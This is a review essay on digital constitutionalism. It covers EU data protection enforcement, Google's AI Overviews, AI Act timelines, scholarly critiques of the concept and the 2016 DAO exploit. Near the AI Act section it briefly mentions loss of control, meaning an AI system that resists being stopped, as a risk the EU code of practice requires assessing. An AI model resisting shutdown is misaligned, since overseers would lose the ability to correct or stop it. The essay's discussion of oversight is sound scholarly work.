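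Gentile, in *The (In)Effectiveness of EU Data Protection*, replies to critics of the EU's data protection law while granting that they have reasons. Their complaints include that procedural duties hide the fact that the same business model survives, and that the law is too broad to enforce. Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition database, illustrates the enforcement problem. The Italian and French authorities each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the French authority imposed a further penalty the next year for not complying with its order.

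The law has become stronger in at least one respect. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information" about the logic of an automated decision, but Pollicino fears that companies will supply a formal account that explains nothing. In a case from Austria, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of her credit score. The ECJ ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the scoring company had actually used her data, and that a formula alone was not enough.

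### Liberal, societal and global elements

Biber's abstract does not name the provisions that reflect liberal, societal and global constitutionalism, but the EU's digital laws offer plausible candidates.

| Perspective | A provision that fits it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal | AI Act, Article 86 | Lets a person ask for an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that seriously affects her |
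| Societal | AI Act, Article 56 | Provides for codes of practice that companies, academics and civil society help to write |
| Global | GDPR, Article 45 | Allows data to flow freely to countries whose protection the Commission judges adequate |

The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a useful test of Biber's hope that the perspectives complement one another. Many outsiders commented on the drafts, so society had a part in shaping the rules, but Meta refused to sign. The company was still bound by the AI Act, so in this case the liberal idea of binding law made up for a weakness in the societal one. The global example gives less support to Biber's hope, since under Article 45 of the GDPR the EU alone decides whether other countries' laws are good enough.

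### Google's AI Overviews

Pollicino published a book in Italian, *Costituzionalismo digitale*, in 2025 and has since turned from platforms to AI systems that answer questions. His main example in the 2026 article is AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts above its search results. On 15 October 2025 FIEG, the federation of Italian newspaper publishers, complained about them to AGCOM, the Italian communications regulator. FIEG called the feature a "traffic killer" because people who have read a summary have less reason to visit the newspapers it draws on.

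Pollicino thinks that lost revenue is a smaller problem than how information is selected and summarised. Someone searching for a proposed pension reform used to choose from a list of sources, but now first sees a single answer whose claims a company's system has selected. Courts and elections can restrain power only if citizens can learn from several sources what the powerful are doing. He therefore treats disinformation as a symptom of a deeper problem with the system that selects and summarises information.

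He draws too sharp a contrast with an older world of accountable editors. Google ranked the news by secret criteria long before it used AI to summarise it, and many newspapers belong to owners with interests of their own. The complaint also comes from businesses that compete with Google for readers' attention, so it is more evidence of a dispute than of harm to democracy. But a summary goes further than a ranking, because the reader may never see that the sources disagree.

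The example also shows a gap in Pollicino's earlier remedy, the procedures the DSA gives users. Those procedures start from a decision against somebody, such as a suspension. When Google summarises an article, it does not remove it, and a reader who gets a misleading answer has no decision to appeal. The DSA's duty on the largest search engines to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to media pluralism, fits this case better. Competition law offers another route, and in December 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was using publishers' content for its AI services on unfair terms.

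### Oversight across a system's life

Pollicino's new proposal is to oversee AI systems from the design stage onwards. He argues that European law has too often responded only after a scandal, and cites COMPAS, Clearview and the Italian data protection authority's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. He says the ban directly influenced the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. That is only partly right, since EU member states had already added general-purpose AI to their version of the bill in December 2022. His reason for acting early, which does not depend on this history, is that systems that learn from data are hard to explain afterwards and harm can spread before a court hears the first case.

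Suppose a city wants software to select housing-benefit claims for investigation. Under Pollicino's approach, the city and the supplier would have to record what the system is meant to achieve and where its data came from before the city bought it. Once the system was running, they would log each version and each human intervention so that a court could reconstruct a decision. The official who checks the results would need the training and authority to reject them, because Pollicino does not accept "ritual assent" as oversight. A family that lost its benefit could get reasons it understood and, if necessary, an urgent order to restore payment. The supplier could not escape responsibility through its contract with the city, and it might have to prove that its system was not at fault.

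This would help the family more than a right to sue two years later. It would also cost money, and a small city might respond by merely filling in forms. Pollicino recognizes that danger and leaves open whether the EU's rules will amount to a "constitutional restoration" or a compliance exercise that makes opacity look legitimate. He thinks the answer depends on the expertise of regulators and the courage of judges.

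### The AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act contains many of the duties Pollicino wants, but they are taking effect in stages. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The Commission's power to fine those makers began in August 2026.

The strictest continuing duties, on documentation, logging and human oversight, apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in recruitment, credit, welfare, policing and courts. Under the 2024 text, most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. These duties would help the family in the housing example more than the rest of the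 Act, but on that timetable the family would also wait longest for them. The duties would still not cover AI Overviews, because search summaries are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

None of the handbook's forty chapter titles mentions generative AI, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) or loss of control, the risk that people could no longer direct or stop an AI system. Gentile's chapter discusses ChatGPT and mentions copyright suits over generative AI, but it uses the phrase "loss of control" to describe how some people feel about AI. In an article covering systems that pursue complex goals with little human intervention, Pollicino worries that human oversight will shrink to checking afterwards, but does not discuss a system that resists being stopped. The EU's code of practice addresses that subject and lists loss of control among the risks that signatories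 must assess in their most powerful models.

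## The dispute over the concept and the handbook's place in the field

The main critiques of digital constitutionalism date from 2022 to 2024, and two defences followed in 2025. Several of the critics also wrote for the handbook, so the dispute continues in the book.

### Constitutions without constitutionalism

In 2022 the legal scholars Jane Reis Gonçalves Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller called digital constitutionalism a "loose concept". Scholars were applying the term to campaigners' declarations, court judgments, statutes and companies' own rules, which made it too broad to explain much about any of them. Pereira and Iglesias Keller also thought the term could do harm. If a company gives its terms of service a solemn preamble and sets up something like a court, it may seem to have accepted limits on its power when it has only adopted constitutional language. They called the result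 "constitutions without constitutionalism".

Róisín Costello turned this worry into a test in 2023. She argues that constitutionalism requires structural limits on power, binding rules, clear and non-arbitrary enforcement, and respect for fundamental rights. She finds that the rules technology companies write for themselves meet only the last requirement. She would replace the phrase "digital constitutionalism" with public and private "policy".

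Celeste (2025), in *Conceptual Approaches to Digital Constitutionalism*, replies to both critiques. He grants that the term has no agreed meaning. When he asked ChatGPT to define it in August 2023, he got a confident answer with ten "key elements", but rephrasing the question produced the answer that no standard definition existed. He points out that scholars have never agreed on a definition of "constitution" either, and he sees the variety of theories as a sign that the subject is complicated.

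Celeste answers the charge of flattering companies by saying that scholars use constitutional standards as a "litmus test" of how far a platform has moved towards the protections that people have against states. They may find that it hasn't moved far. He accepts that companies use the same language partly as marketing. His answer defends careful scholars well enough, but it doesn't stop companies from borrowing their words. His own examples of the term's spread include Facebook's 2019 report on its plans for the Oversight Board.

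He is less persuasive when he says that traditional lawyers are repeating their objections to global constitutionalism (the theory that international law has constitutional features of its own), because an old objection may still be a good one.

### Golia and the limits of individual rights

Angelo Golia wants the project to succeed, and his *Critique of digital constitutionalism* (2023) tries to rebuild it. He begins with *Lloyd v Google*, a 2021 judgment of the UK Supreme Court. Richard Lloyd, who had run a consumer group, accused Google of using the data of more than four million people for commercial purposes without their knowledge. English law has no general class action, so he sued as a representative of everyone affected. The court unanimously ruled for Google, holding that each person would have to prove financial loss or distress and that losing control of one's data was not enough.

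Golia argues that the judges applied familiar liberal principles, and that campaigners who share those principles can say little against the result. Digital constitutionalists describe power that is collective, crosses borders and does not belong to the state. They then propose remedies designed for use against the state, mostly rights that individuals enforce in court.

Golia's alternative is societal constitutionalism. In Teubner's version, modern society consists of systems such as politics, the economy and science, which run on power, money and truth. Each tends to expand at the expense of the others and can do damage without anyone intending it. For example, universities that reward researchers for the number of papers they publish encourage ghost-writing and manipulated data. On this view, norms are constitutional if they both enable such a system and restrain it. Golia wants the people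 a system affects to be able to contest its rules, whatever their citizenship, and he sees promise in proposals for a collective right to contest AI.

He also rejects Celeste's claim that technology disturbed a constitutional balance. In his view, there was no balance before the internet, and constitutional theory had merely obscured its absence. Celeste replies that by "equilibrium" he meant only that norms existed for the problems of the time, not that society was just. The clarification helps, but *Lloyd* counts against it, because the requirement that every claimant prove an individual loss had frustrated victims of mass harm long before smartphones.

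A better reply to Golia is that an ordinary legislature could fix the problem in *Lloyd*. Since 2015, UK law has allowed a representative to claim for everyone harmed by a breach of competition law, except those who opt out, and Parliament could extend this to data protection. The case is therefore clearer evidence of a gap in the law on remedies than of the failure of state-centred theory. Golia's argument is stronger where the legislature has little leverage over the company, as in many of the African countries Abdulrauf writes about.

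### Soft law and treaties

Monika Zalnieriute objected in 2023 that digital constitutionalists settle for too little by relying on soft law, meaning standards without legal force, and on procedures such as transparency. Her proposed reforms include a treaty that would bind technology companies directly.

Yilma (2025), in *Reimagining digital constitutionalism*, thinks such a treaty is close to impossible. The UN Human Rights Council set up a working group in 2014 to draft one for transnational companies in general. An early text seemed to place duties directly on companies, but later versions dropped them because powerful states and companies objected. The United States asked the group to give up the project. More than ten years on, the group has not finished the text.

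Yilma argues that soft law can become binding law, and his best example is the AI Act. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in 2019, the Commission drew on them for its 2021 proposal, and the final Act refers to them. He admits that it is hard to prove that a declaration caused a statute. The example also favours his argument, because the Commission had the power to follow its own guidelines with a bill, which the civil society groups behind the African Declaration did not.

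### Terzis and the law that built the companies

In 2024, Petros Terzis, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, published the most hostile critique of the concept. Scholars such as De Gregorio look for a new balance of power among states, companies and users. Terzis believes they start from a false history, in which technology companies became powerful because the law was absent or too fragmented to stop them.

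Terzis argues that the law helped to build that power. The European Commission cleared Google's purchase of the advertising company DoubleClick in 2008, which strengthened Google's hold on online advertising. Under the GDPR, direct marketing can be a legitimate reason to process personal data. He also doubts that digital companies are as exceptional as the literature suggests. Transnational companies affected people's rights long before the internet, mostly in former colonies, and he suspects that the subject now alarms European lawyers because the harm has reached users in Europe.

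He thinks constitutional language makes this worse by narrowing the debate. People can argue about whether a cookie banner complies with the GDPR, but they don't get to decide whether apps should track them at all. A platform's user is also not much like a citizen, since she can accept or refuse the terms but cannot negotiate them. If lawyers call this arrangement constitutional, they may help make it permanent.

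Yilma replies that Terzis has mistaken De Gregorio's version for the whole field and overlooked civil society declarations. That is partly true, but it does not answer Terzis's objection, because a declaration of digital rights can leave the advertising business unquestioned, just as a statute can.

De Gregorio's own work offers a better defence, because his account of the e-Commerce Directive already shows the law creating private power. Some of Terzis's examples are also one-sided. The GDPR gives people an absolute right to object to direct marketing, and in 2023 the ECJ held that Meta could not rely on its own legitimate interests to personalise advertising without users' consent. Terzis says the AI Act leaves police able to use live facial recognition almost indiscriminately, but the Act bans this in public places, with listed exceptions that generally need prior authorisation.

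His complaint about the narrow agenda is harder to answer. None of the procedures open to the suspended user in Milan lets her ask whether a social network should be funded by advertising. De Gregorio has written that digital constitutionalism would not mean intervening in the market. If so, it barely addresses the source of the power it is meant to limit.

### Yilma's more modest definition

Yilma is a founding member of the Digital Constitutionalism Network, but he concedes a good deal to the critics. He says the scholarship is disjointed and its authors rarely respond to one another. He had earlier criticised the declarations for adding to an inflation of rights.

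Yilma's solution is to claim less by calling digital constitutionalism a "discourse", meaning a discussion about a serious matter. He thinks Celeste's term, "ideology", suggests more permanence and coherence than it has. The discussion is unfinished, consists mostly of exhortation, and changes things slowly. Civil society groups wrote over two thirds of the declarations in Redeker, Gill and Gasser's survey, and they wrote them to persuade. Such documents state aspirations, so it is a mistake to ask whether they pass Costello's test.

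This reply addresses Costello's objection, but it weakens the case for the word "constitutionalism". If the texts only aspire to constitutional status, "digital rights campaigning" would describe them just as well. Yilma responds that aspirations sometimes come true, and notes that the Greek constitution and the highest constitutional judges of France and Costa Rica have recognized internet access. But all three examples predate Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations of mass surveillance by the United States and its allies, and Yilma himself says the declarations became much more influential only after those revelations.

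Yilma also criticises scholars who treat EU legislation, European judgments or Meta's Oversight Board as digital constitutionalism, because he regards these only as possible results of the movement. Those he cites include De Gregorio and Pollicino, two of the handbook's three editors. On his definition, the chapter on digital bills of rights would be central to the subject, and many of the chapters on particular areas of law would be about the movement's effects.

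### Doubters in the handbook

Matthias Kettemann and Anna Sophia Tiedeke make the most direct criticism of the field in any of the handbook's public abstracts. Kettemann and Tiedeke (2025), in *Normativities, Normative Orders, and Pluralism*, identify three problems:

- **Concepts moved out of context.** A lawyer might call the Oversight Board a supreme court, for example, although no legislature can respond to its rulings.
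- **Description mixed with analysis.** "Facebook has a constitution" could report how the company talks about itself, or it could be a finding about how its rules work.
- **Norms left out.** A scholar who looks only for things that resemble constitutions may miss the rules that Wikipedia's volunteers make for one another, or the technical standards that decide which devices can connect.

The examples are illustrations and do not come from the abstract. Kettemann and Tiedeke attribute all three problems to scholars not stating what they take law to be. Leibniz-HBI's *Digital Constitutionalism Rethought* (2025), a summary from Kettemann's research institute, presents the chapter as encouragement to develop constitutional theory critically. Kettemann and Tiedeke would redefine the field as the study of "meta-norms", which emerge within and between different systems of rules. The DSA's requirement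 that platforms apply their terms with due regard for fundamental rights may be a meta-norm, since it is a rule in one system about how to apply the rules of another. The abstract leaves open whether meta-norms would determine which system should yield when two conflict.

Golia also has a chapter, *Societal Constitutionalism*, written with Teubner (Golia and Teubner, 2025). In the abstract, they describe a "close but conflicted relationship" between their theory and digital constitutionalism. They offer the theory as a complement to state-centred and global approaches, a milder position than the subtitle's "Deconstruction of State-Centrism" might suggest. One of their main concepts, "generalization/respecification", means taking a principle such as due process out of the form it has in the state and working out what it requires elsewhere. De Gregorio and Pollicino propose something similar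 when they ask lawyers to reinterpret old principles for companies.

The contents list at Wildy gives the full titles of two more chapters that bear on the dispute. One is Moritz Schramm's "Averting Zombie Mode: Learning from (the Critique of) Global Constitutionalism". His lessons are not clear from the title alone, but in 2022 he wrote about what platforms could learn from democratic theory. Golia cites that essay when he calls democratisation a weak spot of both digital and global constitutionalism.

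Julie Cohen, an American scholar of law and technology, contributed "Information Capitalism as Phase Shift: Challenges for Digital Constitutionalism" to the handbook. Her earlier work is close to Terzis's position, and he relies on it. In *Between Truth and Power* (2019), she argues that law has helped to produce the information economy and is changing in the process. She compares this with the period from the late nineteenth century, when conflicts over the harms of industry transformed the American legal system. The editors therefore included a scholar who had already made the historical argument that Terzis accuses the field of missing.

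Aziz Huq wrote the chapter on the United States. No public abstract gives its argument, but Golia names a 2022 essay by Huq as one of the few works to examine the field's assumptions critically. Zalnieriute and Iglesias Keller are also contributors. Iglesias Keller co-wrote the 2022 critique of the "loose concept" and later the handbook's chapter on digital bills of rights.

### The DAO

Blockchain is a good test of whether scholars stretch the word "constitution" too far. A blockchain is a shared ledger that many computers maintain without a central operator, and some of its supporters hoped that software could replace officials and courts. Morshed Mannan, Primavera De Filippi and Wessel Reijers wrote the handbook's chapter on blockchain.

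The DAO was an investment fund that ran on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. It had no managers. Investors voted on projects, and a program held the money and carried out their decisions. Under the fund's terms, the code prevailed over any description of it in ordinary language.

On 17 June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in the code. When an investor withdrew money, the program sent the ether before updating the balance. The attacker wrote a second program that, each time it received a payment, requested another before the first program updated the balance. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the fund, into a separate account, where the rules froze it for several weeks.

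Ethereum's users had to decide what to do before the attacker could withdraw the money. Some argued that the attacker had only done what the code allowed. Others wanted to change the ledger and return the money. An informal vote favoured the change, though holders of only a small share of all ether took part. On 20 July most of the network switched to new software that let investors recover their funds. A minority refused and continued the old ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

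Reijers, Mannan, De Filippi and colleagues examined the case in an earlier article, *Now the Code Runs Itself* (2018). They compare rules written into a blockchain with the theory of the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, in which law forms a self-contained order and each norm takes its validity from a higher one. Carl Schmitt, Kelsen's German opponent, mocked the idea of a legal machine that runs itself and argued that private interests could combine to capture it. The article concludes that government by code has the same inherent weakness, because people outside the code can still bend the system to their interests even though its rules seem to leave no room for anyone's will.

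A critic can accept that conclusion without agreeing that Ethereum had a constitution. By Costello's test, Ethereum did have a structural limit on power, because no single person could rewrite the ledger. Its code was also binding until enough people chose to replace it. But enforcement was much less consistent. In November 2017, another software fault froze more than 500,000 ether belonging to users of Parity, a digital wallet, and the community declined to rescue them. The code also did not protect fundamental rights.

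In 2016, Ethereum faced a constitutional question about who may change the basic rules and by what procedure. The word "constitutional" is useful here because it directs attention to that decision, which talk of self-executing code had obscured. It is misleading if it suggests that users had already agreed on an answer. The losing side could also leave with a complete copy of the ledger, an option that citizens and Facebook users lack.

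### A field that has not agreed on its subject

There is plenty of evidence that digital constitutionalism exists as a field. Besides the handbook, it has a research network with a database, and a blog that runs an annual school. The Digital Constitutionalism Network lists books by its members, such as *Constitutionalising Social Media*. In 2023, Celeste, De Gregorio, Golia and Zalnieriute all published in the same volume of an American law journal. Teubner and Golia (2023) introduced a symposium in that volume with *Societal Constitutionalism in the Digital World*.

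The term is also used outside universities. Celeste cites a 2022 study for the European Parliament and a 2020 article on Brazil's constitutional courts that Gilmar Mendes, a judge on Brazil's Supreme Court, co-wrote. Both predate the handbook, so they show the influence of the idea rather than the book.

There is still too little evidence to say that the handbook has consolidated the field. Luiss University's repository showed one citation of Golia and Teubner's chapter in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly works. That count is little evidence of the influence of a chapter from 2025, and even less of the influence of the other thirty-nine. Reviewers often wait for the printed volume. It is not yet known how many teachers assign the chapters or whether any court or legislature has relied on them.

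Celeste's counter-critique comes from *Digital Constitutionalism*, a rival 386-page collection that the German publisher Nomos published in 2025, edited by Indra Spiecker genannt Döhmann, Laura Schertel Mendes and Ricardo Campos. It is free to read and much narrower than the handbook, concentrating on Europe and Brazil. But it probably covers Brazil in more depth, with separate chapters on the Supreme Court, data protection and access to 5G, whereas the handbook has one chapter on all of Latin America. A chapter on self-regulation also has a section on the theoretical and practical shortcomings of digital constitutionalism.

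Unlike a printed chapter, the Network's database can be updated with new declarations. Yilma hopes that the Network's workshops will bring critics and supporters together to find common conceptual ground. Celeste has a part in all three enterprises, however, so they are weaker evidence of a growing field than three projects with no scholar in common would be.

The scholars in this dispute are in frequent contact but still disagree about what counts as digital constitutionalism. An editor and a leading critic can at least share a framework, since the three perspectives that Biber looks for in EU law are the ones De Abreu Duarte, De Gregorio and Golia set out together in 2023. But De Gregorio considers the DSA a leading example of digital constitutionalism, while Yilma considers it at most a result of the movement, and Terzis argues that it helps commercial value continue to determine what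 people see. Because the handbook's chapters differ on the definition, anyone who cites it for one will have to specify the chapter.
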